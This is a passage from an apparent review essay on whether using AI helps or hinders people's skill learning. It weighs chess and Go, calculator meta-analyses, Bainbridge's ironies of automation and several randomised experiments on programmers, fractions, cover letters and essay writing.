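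Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players made better and more original decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Lira and colleagues note that elite players also say the programs have inspired them by showing them moves they had never seen. The research compared play before and after the programs appeared, with no randomly chosen group that trained without them, so other changes in the game may have contributed. Some players may also have memorised moves the programs often play, but a move that a player can recall and use at the board is still part of what she knows.

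An important difference from office work is that the rules ban the programs during competitive games. A player who relies on the program instead of thinking for herself in training will lose when she has to play without it. Her public rating measures how well she plays unaided, so she has a strong reason to use the program to learn. An accountant can usually use AI all day, and her employer pays for the finished accounts regardless of who or what prepared them.

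Board games are also unusually easy to learn from. The rules never change, and a program can judge any move within seconds. A manager may wait a year to find out whether she hired the right person, and even then she won't know how the other candidates would have done. Macnamara and colleagues found that practice explained 24% of the variation in performance on highly predictable tasks, such as running, but only 4% on unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft.

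Chess and Go therefore show that people can become experts alongside a much stronger AI, but they are weak evidence about what happens when nobody ever has to work without it. Universities and professional bodies could create an incentive like the players' by holding examinations without AI.

### A model of the trade-off

AI may take practice away from a trainee, but it may also let her see many more cases. A simple model shows how these effects could balance. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on AI users.

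In many laboratory tasks, people improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists describe this pattern with the power law of practice. Suppose that a trainee's errors are proportional to N⁻⁰·³, where N is the number of cases she has worked through. On this curve she needs about ten times as much practice to halve her errors. AI changes the amount of practice in three ways:

- *k* is the number of cases she sees with AI for each case she would have seen without it.
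- *d* is the share of those cases that she delegates.
- *v* is how much a delegated case teaches her, compared with one she does by hand. If she learns nothing from it, *v* is 0. If she learns just as much, *v* is 1.

Her effective practice is then:

N × k × (1 − d + v × d)

Suppose that she would work through 1,000 cases in a year without AI, and that with AI she delegates 80% of her cases.

| Cases seen with AI | Value of a delegated case (*v*) | Effective practice | Errors compared with no AI |
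|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 62% more |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 600 | 17% more |
| 3,000 | 0 | 600 | 17% more |
| 3,000 | 0.17 | about 1,000 | the same |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 1,800 | 16% fewer |

If she sees three times as many cases, she breaks even when a delegated case teaches her about a sixth as much as one she does herself. In general, the break-even value of *v* is 1 − (1 − 1/k)/d. When AI does not increase the number of cases, *k* and the break-even value are both 1, so delegation reduces her practice unless a delegated case teaches her as much as one she does herself. Students are usually in this situation because their courses have a fixed number of assignments. An employee may see more cases with AI, but only if her employer has more work to give her.

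The research on instruction suggests that *v* varies widely. For a beginner who studies the AI's solution step by step, it could be close to 1 or even higher, since worked examples can teach more than solving problems. As she becomes more skilled, *v* should fall. If she forwards the AI's draft without reading it, *v* is close to 0 from the start. The model gives *v* a single value, so it leaves out these differences. It also treats all cases as equally instructive, although the 20% that she keeps may be the hardest and teach her the most. But she may be unable to make sense of the hard cases without the easy ones she gave away.

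A further objection is that the power law describes the average of many learners better than it describes any one of them (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, 2000). An individual's curve may be closer to an exponential one, on which each additional case removes the same proportion of the errors that practice can still remove. If a trainee's errors halve with every 200 cases and can in principle fall to zero, she makes 16 times as many errors after 200 cases as after 1,000. Under the power law, she makes 1.62 times as many. The break-even value is the same under both curves because it depends only on whether her effective practice reaches 1,000 cases.

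## The view that some skills can safely be given up

Few engineers today can use a slide rule, and their bridges are no worse as a result. People have always handed skills over to tools, and supporters of this view expect the same to happen with AI. They accept that someone who delegates to AI may become less able to work alone, but they think what counts is how well she performs with the tool, provided she will always have it.

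### Plato's complaint about writing

In *Phaedrus*, Plato's dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as a way to make people wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. He predicts that people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory, and that they will read a great deal without a teacher and so seem to know much while understanding little.

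Thamus's complaint about writing closely resembles the modern warning about never-skilling. He was probably right that readers would memorise less. But supporters of AI can point out that his complaint survives only because Plato wrote it down, and that writing let people use far more knowledge than anyone could remember.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because writing stores thoughts that somebody has already had, while AI can also produce the argument. Socrates also accepts that writing can usefully remind people of a subject they already know. Ke and colleagues similarly propose that medical students show they can reason without AI before they work with it. However, Socrates' complaint that a written text cannot answer questions does not apply to chatbots.

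### The extended mind

Some philosophers argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a process on paper or on a screen should count as part of someone's thinking if we would call it that had it taken place in their head. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, but finding and pressing the button that turns it on the screen takes only about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it does the same job as imagining the turn.

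Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, an invented man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in the notebook, while a woman called Inga remembers it. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. If they are right, testing people without the AI they always use is like testing Otto without his notebook.

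One objection is that a notebook, unlike a brain, can be lost. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains fail too, for example when people are drunk or asleep, and that a tool only has to be available whenever the person needs it. A chatbot that an employee can open at any time may meet this condition as well as the notebook does.

Their other conditions are harder for a chatbot to meet. Otto automatically accepts what he reads in his notebook, and he wrote it there because he had already accepted it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the second condition is essential. A chatbot's answer to a new question doesn't meet it, because the user has never considered that answer before. The user meets the first condition only if she trusts the chatbot without checking, which is what its critics fear.

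The theory also leaves open whether relying on a tool is wise. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. On their account he has a false belief, and he walks to the wrong place. An AI system could likewise count as part of a person's mind and still mislead them.

*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* applies these ideas to students, along with distributed cognition, a related theory of how people and their tools share mental work. Researchers using this approach look at what the student contributes, such as setting the goal and writing the prompt. This is a useful addition to the third view, because assisted performance alone doesn't distinguish a student who shaped the whole essay from one who typed a single sentence.

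### What happened with calculators

The pocket calculator offers better evidence than Plato or Otto, because researchers spent decades testing its effect on arithmetic. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviews two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies of calculators in mathematics lessons, and Ellington (2003) pooled 54, most of them more recent. The table shows the average lead, in standard deviations, of students who used calculators over students who did not.

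| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, calculators banned in the test | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, calculators allowed in the test | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Students who had learned with calculators scored well ahead of those who had learned without them when the test allowed calculators, and about level or slightly ahead when it did not. Most of their advantage in calculation therefore depended on having the tool, but on average learning with it had not weakened their skills.

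Hembree and Dessart found an exception in Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten years old. In seven studies, pupils who used calculators scored 0.15 SD below the other group on tests without them, so the average calculator user did better than about 44 of every 100 pupils in that group. Hembree's dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), concluded that sustained use in that grade appears to damage basic skills. Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), an earlier version of her analysis, found no such loss among average students from kindergarten to Grade 8. But a small loss in one grade might not show up in a result that combines nine years of schooling.

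Later evidence gives some support to the idea that age matters. Hodgen and colleagues cite an analysis of a 2007 international mathematics test, in which countries that let pupils use calculators freely had lower scores in the English Year 5 (Grade 4) but higher scores in Year 9. These countries also differ from the rest in many other ways. Within England, a five-year study linked lower attainment both to using calculators on most days and to hardly using them. Hodgen and colleagues conclude that primary school pupils should not use calculators every day.

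How teachers used calculators also mattered. In one English project, children had calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers also taught them to calculate mentally by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up study, these children were more fluent in arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less often. Because the project also changed the teaching, the calculators may not explain the difference.

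Oakley and colleagues worry that a child who always uses a calculator will lack a feel for numbers. The meta-analyses suggest that this does not happen to most students who use one in class. They are weaker evidence that schools could stop teaching arithmetic, because the pooled studies generally added calculators to traditional lessons. Most of the studies in Ellington's later analysis tested students immediately after the lessons, and too few retested them later to show whether the skills lasted.

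A calculator also does less of the work than a chatbot. A student with a word problem about train times has to decide which numbers to divide before she can use a calculator, but she may not have to decide anything if she gives the whole problem to a chatbot.

### When AI does the work better

People who argue today for giving up some skills can accept that AI erodes them. Their reasoning is that if AI does a task better than a trained person, being able to do it without AI adds little to the result, and a trainee could spend the years of training learning something else. The case is strongest where the tool is always available and other skills don't build on the one being given up.

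For example, suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 80 of every 100 difficult cases, while physicians working without it correctly diagnose 50. If the patients only need a diagnosis, a hospital has little reason to prefer a doctor who can work without the system.

But a doctor also has to examine patients and persuade them to take their medicine, and she may need practice in diagnosis to do both well. The system is wrong in 20 of the 100 cases. If a hospital wants someone to find those errors, it has to decide what that person needs to know.

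### Bainbridge's reply

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants where computers control the process while a human operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part.

She argues that operators' physical skills decline without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades when people rarely use it. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, and they then need more skill than on an ordinary day.

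New operators also have trouble acquiring this knowledge, because people develop it by using it and finding out whether they were right. Bainbridge doubts that they would understand or remember much of it from classroom teaching alone. She notes a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The professor in the Brookings essay makes the same point about people who became experts before AI.

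Even skilled people are poor at watching for rare faults. According to experiments that Bainbridge cites, people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because they can copy numbers without taking them in.

Her most fundamental objection is that designers use a computer for some decisions because human judgment is not good enough, and then ask a human to judge whether the computer decided correctly. She writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because when the two disagree, nobody can say which to believe.

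Bainbridge's short paper argues from earlier studies and contains no experiment of her own. Later writers still find it useful. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* uses case studies from three fields to argue that the ironies remained even though computers had become faster and more reliable. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the ironies to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person watches for mistakes.

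An operator in a plant's control room may have seconds to respond, while an office worker such as a lawyer can often spend an afternoon on a contract. Bainbridge thinks that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so her points about attention and speed apply less to the lawyer, but her point about knowledge applies just as much.

### What checking requires

Some work is much easier to check than to do, so people can give up the skill of doing it if they keep the smaller skill of checking it. A student who cannot solve an equation can still put an answer into it and see whether the two sides match. Someone who has forgotten long division can estimate that 4,182 divided by 41 is about 100 and reject an answer of 1,020. Hodgen and colleagues cite research that recommends teaching pupils to estimate so that they can check answers in this way.

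A legal memo is harder to check. The trainee can look up every case the memo cites, but she will not notice that it leaves out the most important one unless she knows that case exists or does the research herself. A doctor has the same problem when an AI's list of possible diagnoses leaves one out. Finding an omission takes much of the knowledge needed to do the work.

Checking can even make results worse. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 diagnoses by an AI system that is right 80 times. If she wrongly overrules 10% of the correct diagnoses, she introduces eight errors. She must then fix eight of the system's 20 errors to break even. If the system were right 99 times, overruling correct diagnoses at the same rate would introduce about ten errors, and she could fix at most one.

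A hospital with such a reliable system could remove the doctor from this step, as the third view would suggest, or train her to be a much better judge. Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would get so little practice. A cheaper remedy is for the doctor to order another test when she disagrees, instead of overruling the system. If she is wrong to disagree, the test takes time and money but does not by itself produce a wrong diagnosis.

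People can also judge a system by its record. A hospital manager who cannot diagnose anyone could compare thousands of AI diagnoses with later test results. This works when the correct answers become known reliably and soon. It works less well for a business strategy, whose results may take years to appear. A doctor also cannot tell from a good average record whether the AI is wrong about the patient in front of her.

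AI could also check AI. Bainbridge accepted that machines have to watch for rare faults, because people can't, but asked who would notice when the alarm system failed. A second AI system helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. The second adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first, and two systems trained on similar data may well miss some of the same ones.

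In mathematics, nobody has to trust an AI system or repeat its reasoning if it writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every logical step. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove, which takes some mathematical knowledge but far less than finding the proof. Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean, because nobody can write down exact rules for what makes a diagnosis or a contract correct.

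Software falls in between, since programmers can run a program and test it. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day now directs AI systems that write 2,000, which she has to review. She is unlikely to read them all as carefully as she once read her own, so she has to rely on automated tests, other AI systems and her sense of where mistakes are likely.

A company might produce a great deal of software this way. But because the engineers had AI's help, the output would not show whether they had kept their skills or whether someone who had never programmed without AI could do the same job. Many experienced engineers learned to program before AI could do it for them, as Bainbridge's operators had once run their plants by hand. Newcomers may have less practice finding and fixing errors, which is a large part of reviewing code.

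### Where the three views part

The dispute turns on five questions:

1. What can people still do when the AI is taken away? They may have learned less than they would have by practising alone, just as much, or more.
2. Who loses or gains? The answer may differ between beginners, who have yet to acquire a skill, and trained professionals, who may lose skills that they stop using.
3. Which kind of use makes the difference? The main disagreement is about how much a finished answer can teach, and it is unclear which use people will choose when nobody makes them.
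4. How long do the effects last? An early loss or gain could fade within weeks or last for a whole career.
5. Does the loss matter? If the tool is always there and people can check its work without the old skill, they may be able to let the skill go. If checking depends on that skill, somebody has to keep learning it, even where AI does the work better.

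## What people can do alone after one session with AI

After a single session with AI, people sometimes know less than those who worked without it and sometimes know more. Two recent experiments found losses, one among programmers and one among adults doing fractions and reading exercises. Two others found gains, one in writing cover letters and one in learning about a new technology. All four assigned participants at random and tested them without AI. The results may differ because of what the AI supplied, what practice it replaced and whether participants had a reason to learn.

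### Programmers with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 engineers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of the engineers used Python at least once a week. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ticks every second while other parts of the program run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone received $150. The engineers knew that a quiz would follow, but they were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

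The quiz had 14 questions about concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, so the average engineer in the AI group did better than only about 23 of every 100 in the other group. (The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

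The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding bugs and narrowest on questions about reading code. The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical engineer with AI. Some of these errors were instructive. For example, Python shows a warning when a programmer starts a Trio operation but forgets to make the program wait for it, and the quiz covered that idea. Shen and Tamkin credit such errors for the higher scores of the group without AI, but they did not vary the number of errors to test this.

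Anthropic describes the engineers as "mostly junior" in its summary of the trial, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had been coding for less than four years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but the trial tested how people who could already program learned one new tool, so it provides little evidence about people who are learning to program.

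Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How the engineers used the AI | Engineers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
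| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 engineers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so this gap doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. If so, they should be compared with similar engineers in the group without AI, who may have scored well above that group's 67% average. The engineers who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have already been lost. The groups are also very small, and Anthropic states that this part of the analysis does not establish cause and effect.

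Extra work did not help unless it involved thinking. Nine engineers retyped the AI's code and nine pasted it in. The retypers took about as long as the engineers without AI, but scored no better on the quiz than the engineers who pasted.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke agrees in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people who hand a whole task to AI learn much less from it, but he disputes what others have concluded from the trial. He calculates that the AI users were 25% faster, excluding those who spent their time retyping the AI's output. AI probably saves time for people who paste, but his figure is not a fair test because the engineers who pasted may have been faster workers anyway.

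Goedecke also argues that engineers who learn less from each task don't necessarily learn less overall. Suppose an engineer learns 75% as much from each task when she uses AI. If each task also takes 25% less time, she can do a third more tasks and learn the same amount in total. As in the earlier model of practice, this works only if her employer has more work for her. Goedecke still suspects that nothing fully replaces working through code by hand.

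His last complaint is that GPT-4o was already old at the time of the trial. A newer model might have made the work smoother, but GPT-4o could already solve both tasks. Shen and Tamkin did not test AI agents, which write and run code with little human input, but they expect larger losses with them because the user no longer has to think about what to ask.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both how well people did and how often they gave up once the AI was gone. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each.

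In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. One group had a chatbot based on GPT-5 beside the problems. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and both groups worked on three more problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used short reading passages with multiple-choice questions.

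| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before | Gap in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 0.45 SD |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 0.20 SD |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 0.42 SD |

The first experiment overstates the loss. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to make sure everyone left could do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass without knowing how to do fractions. After this and an attention check, the group without AI had lost 26% of its members and the AI group only 3%, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead checked people's skill with three easy problems before anyone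 had AI. The two groups then lost similar shares of their members, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to six, which is the better estimate for fractions.

The evidence that people gave up more easily is weaker than the evidence that they solved fewer problems. In the second experiment, which was the largest, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. Participants also knew that their pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping. Skipping still affects how to read the scores, because a skipped problem counted as unsolved. In the second experiment, the share of problems skipped was about three percentage points higher among people who had used AI, so up to half of the six-point gap in scores may reflect people who did not try. In the reading experiment, skipping could account for up to seven points of the 13-point gap.

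After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who were never given the chatbot. The 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%.

That last figure is a reason to be cautious about the others. People who ignored the chatbot did the same practice problems as the group without AI, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. They were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, even though the three easy problems at the beginning showed no significant difference between the groups. The same kind of hidden difference could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

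Grace Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. People may get used to seeing a problem solved in seconds, so several minutes of their own work feels unusually hard. They may also lose confidence too early because, without working alone, they never find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either idea.

Practice is a simpler explanation for the fractions result. Most adults have not divided fractions for years, and the group without AI had just spent ten minutes doing it. One of the three final problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem. Practice explains the reading result less well, because five short passages are unlikely to make anyone a better reader. But the questions usually asked how the writer of one text would respond to another, and people who had answered them alone may have become used to that pattern.

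### Learning from a finished letter

In both studies, many people who asked AI for finished work learned little from it. Lira and colleagues found the opposite with cover letters, using a tool that only produced finished work.

The main experiment had 2,238 participants. Everyone first rewrote a bad cover letter and read a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words and making key information easy to find. One group then practised on a second letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to those principles. A second group practised without the tool, and a third did not practise at all. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI, and most did so again the next day.

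On the first test, people who had practised with AI wrote letters that were 0.38 SD better than those of people who had practised alone. The next day their lead was 0.41 SD. They had learned more even though they spent slightly less time practising, typed less and reported less effort. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

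However, people who practised alone wrote no better than people who had not practised at all, either that day or the next. They had spent only about four minutes on one letter, and even an AI model's comment on how to improve it produced no measurable gain. The experiment therefore shows that people learned more from the AI tool than from a few minutes of ineffective practice, but not that they would learn more from it than from a writing course.

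Lira and colleagues compared the AI tool with better alternatives in a further experiment with 2,997 people. Some revised a letter with the tool, some with comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor, and some with Google searches. On the final test, those who had used AI scored 0.46 SD higher than those who had used Google and 0.20 SD higher than those who had the editor's help.

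To find out why the tool worked, the researchers ran another experiment in which one group only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten and could not edit it. This group improved as much as those who practised with the tool, and 0.37 SD more than those who practised alone. They seem to have learned from the example, as algebra students do from worked examples. Nearly everyone who used the tool in the main experiment edited its text before submitting it, but the editing does not appear to be why they improved.

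The grading somewhat favoured the AI group, because GPT-4o scored each letter on the same five principles that the lesson had taught and the tool had applied. People who had seen the tool's work knew what a high-scoring letter looked like. Their lead over those who practised alone was largest on ease of navigation (0.41 SD) and formatting (0.36 SD), and much smaller on readable wording (0.17 SD), so much of what they learned may have been to use bold type and bullet points.

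The researchers checked GPT-4o's scores in several ways. Two human raters who applied the same principles to 100 letters broadly agreed with GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude also scored the AI group higher, though by a smaller margin of 0.28 SD. In the most independent check, people who had not seen the principles read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 54% of their comparisons, against 50% for those who had practised alone and 47% for those who had not practised. In the experiment with editors, the two groups won equally often on this measure. The gain over practising alone is therefore real but modest when ordinary readers judge the letters, and the claim that AI taught better than professional editors depends on how the letters are scored.

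### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used a broader task than a cover letter, one closer to a college assignment, and followed up after a week instead of a day. In a computer lab, they assigned each of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States a subject that few of them knew: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay. All of them had an introductory text and could search the web, and half could also use AI, including a ChatGPT account the researchers provided. They then answered five questions without any help. About a week later, they answered ten new questions and wrote another essay, again without help.

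On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% right, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations (SD). On a longer test a week later, it added 5.1 points, which was also 0.27 SD because scores were less spread out. These estimates include the roughly one third of students with access to AI who did not use it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that those who did use it gained about 0.4 SD on both tests.

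The first gain is only a third of a question out of five, and the second is only half a question out of ten. The first result is also very uncertain, as it is compatible with anything from almost no gain to about 0.5 SD. Despite the average gain, students in the lowest quarter by college grades or admission-test scores gained almost nothing.

Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating. About 17% of the AI group broke the test rules, compared with 5% of the other group, counting both students whom supervisors caught and those who admitted it later. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a third of the gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the gain a week later, when the questions were different.

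The students with AI did not study for longer, but by their own account they spent a smaller share of the time writing and a larger share reading and searching. They also enjoyed the work more. If AI wrote part of the essay and the student used that time to read about carbon capture, she could well do better on questions about it.

Contractor and Reyes classified the students' ChatGPT conversations as explanation or delegation. About half of the students who used the account had only explanatory conversations, about a third only delegated, and a few did both. The table compares each type of user with students who had no AI. Students who did both are counted in both rows.

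| Type of use | First test | Test a week later | First essay, written with AI | Essay a week later, written alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | +0.44 SD | +0.29 SD | +0.05 SD | +0.22 SD |
| Delegation | +0.33 SD | +0.19 SD | +0.54 SD | +0.02 SD |

Students who delegated wrote much better essays while they had AI, but a week later, without it, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had it. The evidence that students who used AI for explanations became better writers is weaker. A week later they scored 0.22 SD higher than students who had never had AI, but this lead was not statistically significant and is too imprecise to distinguish from the 0.02 SD lead of the students who delegated. Across the whole AI group, the later essays improved significantly in clarity of style and relevance to the question, but not in overall quality.

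Even the students who delegated scored no worse than the comparison group on the tests. Their lead a week later could be due to chance, but they showed no sign of the losses that engineers had when they let AI write their code. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the two rows may differ in the kind of student as well as the kind of use.

### Why the results differ

| | Shen and Tamkin | Grace Liu and colleagues | Lira and colleagues, main experiment | Contractor and Reyes |
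|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Code with a new library | Fractions; reading questions | Rewrite cover letters | Learn a topic and write an essay |
| Comparison group | Web search and instructions | Worked alone, mostly with examples or tips at hand | Practised alone for about four minutes | Web search and an introductory text |
| What the AI supplied | Code, fixes or explanations | Answers or hints | A finished letter | Explanations, summaries or drafts |
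| Unaided test | Minutes later | Immediately | The same day and a day later | The same day and a week later |
| Grading | Quiz with a fixed marking scheme | Right or wrong | GPT-4o, with other checks | Multiple choice; people and AI graded essays |
| Extra reward for a good unaided score | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of AI | −0.74 SD | −0.20 to −0.45 SD | +0.38 SD, then +0.41 SD | +0.27 SD, then +0.27 SD |

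AI can help people learn to program as well as hinder them, so the subject being learned does not explain the pattern by itself. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) in which beginners learned programming with an AI code generator. A week later, they were 0.41 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group at modifying code without the generator.

A better explanation is how much of the skill people can see in the finished work. As noted earlier, readers can see most of what makes a letter good, but they can't see the method behind a final answer such as 11/20. Code falls in between, because a reader can see what a program does but not the mistakes its author avoided. The detailed results fit this explanation. The engineers' losses were smallest in reading code, which they had plenty of chances to do with AI, and largest in finding bugs, which they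 mostly didn't have to do. The letter writers gained most in layout, the most visible feature of the examples they saw.

The effect also depends on whether the AI replaced practice that was teaching people something. Each fraction problem the chatbot solved was one less chance to practise what the test would cover. The letter writers lost almost nothing when the tool did their rewriting, because rewriting alone had not improved their letters. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI mainly saved students from writing, while the test measured their knowledge of the subject. When the researchers did test writing, the students who had delegated it showed no gain.

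These two points complicate the advice to ask AI for explanations and never for answers. People learned from the cover-letter tool even though it gave them only finished text. How much people learn from a finished answer depends on whether they can work out from it how to produce the next one.

The experiments also gave people different reasons to learn. Participants could earn more by doing well without AI in both experiments that found gains, but not in either that found losses. Shen and Tamkin also asked their engineers to hurry. One engineer, who had skimmed the introduction to Trio, said afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy". Lira and colleagues think that time pressure and competing incentives would reduce the benefit of their own tool outside an experiment. Nobody has tested whether incentives explain the different results by running the same task with and without a reward for learning.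 If they do, the experiments that found losses may be the better guide to offices, and those that found gains the better guide to courses that end in an exam without AI.

Differences in timing and grading explain less. Both experiments that found losses ended on the day of the AI session, so we can't tell whether the losses would have lasted. The favourable grading probably made the gain in letter writing look larger, but it doesn't account for all of it, because ordinary readers also preferred the AI group's letters to those of people who had practised alone.

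Cheating could distort any of these results. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. They switched recruitment services and checked screen recordings in the main trial. Grace Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other tools and made them enter answers as fractions to discourage calculators. But people working at home can ignore such requests, and it is hard to know which group's scores cheating would raise more.

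Contractor and Reyes collected results from 13 more randomised trials in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it, and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. Losses often came when the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains when it acted as a coach. But the average is a poor guide to how any particular student will do. It combines medical training with school mathematics, and ordinary chatbots with specially designed tutors. It also leaves out the other three studies in the table, two of which found losses.

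### What a single session cannot show

None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to see expertise develop, or to find out whether people use AI differently once they know they will need the skill again.

These studies also don't show what people do with the time they save by using AI. Contractor and Reyes kept students in the lab for most of an hour whether or not they had finished, so both groups spent about the same time learning. Outside the lab, a student who finishes her essay in half the time can stop working. The researchers point out that she could then learn more per minute with AI but still learn less in total than she would have without it.

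These experiments also did not test what happens when AI is wrong. Grace Liu and colleagues gave the chatbot the correct solutions, and Shen and Tamkin chose tasks their assistant could solve, so neither trial could reveal much about mis-skilling.

In the second fractions experiment, people who had asked the chatbot for answers seem to have done worse on the final problems than they would have done after practising alone. The results do not show that anyone lost a skill, though. These people solved a smaller share of the final problems than of the easy ones at the start, but the final problems were harder on average.

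How much a small loss matters depends on whether it fades. Suppose, as an invented example, that each week of using AI puts a student 0.2 SD further behind, and that half of the gap closes before the next week. Her gap will never exceed 0.4 SD. If none of it closes, she will be 2 SD behind after ten weeks, enough to put an average student near the bottom of the class. An experiment with one session can estimate the size of each new loss, but measuring how quickly the gap closes takes repeated tests over weeks or months.

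## Months of AI use in schools and universities

The single-session experiments took place outside ordinary classes. School and university trials tested AI in real courses, often with younger learners, and the longest ran for two school years. Students learned less with AI in some trials and more in others. The trials differed in what the AI did, who supervised its use and how much students used it.

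### Answers or hints in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics at a large high school in Turkey in 2023. One group had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which would solve any problem they typed in. A second had a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. A third practised without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part, in four 90-minute sessions. The students then took an exam without AI.

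The table uses figures from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* and sets the result of the group without AI at 100 on both measures.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 227 | about 100 |

For example, if the students without AI had averaged 60 points in the exam, those who had practised with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues think that students tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and so did worse on their own.

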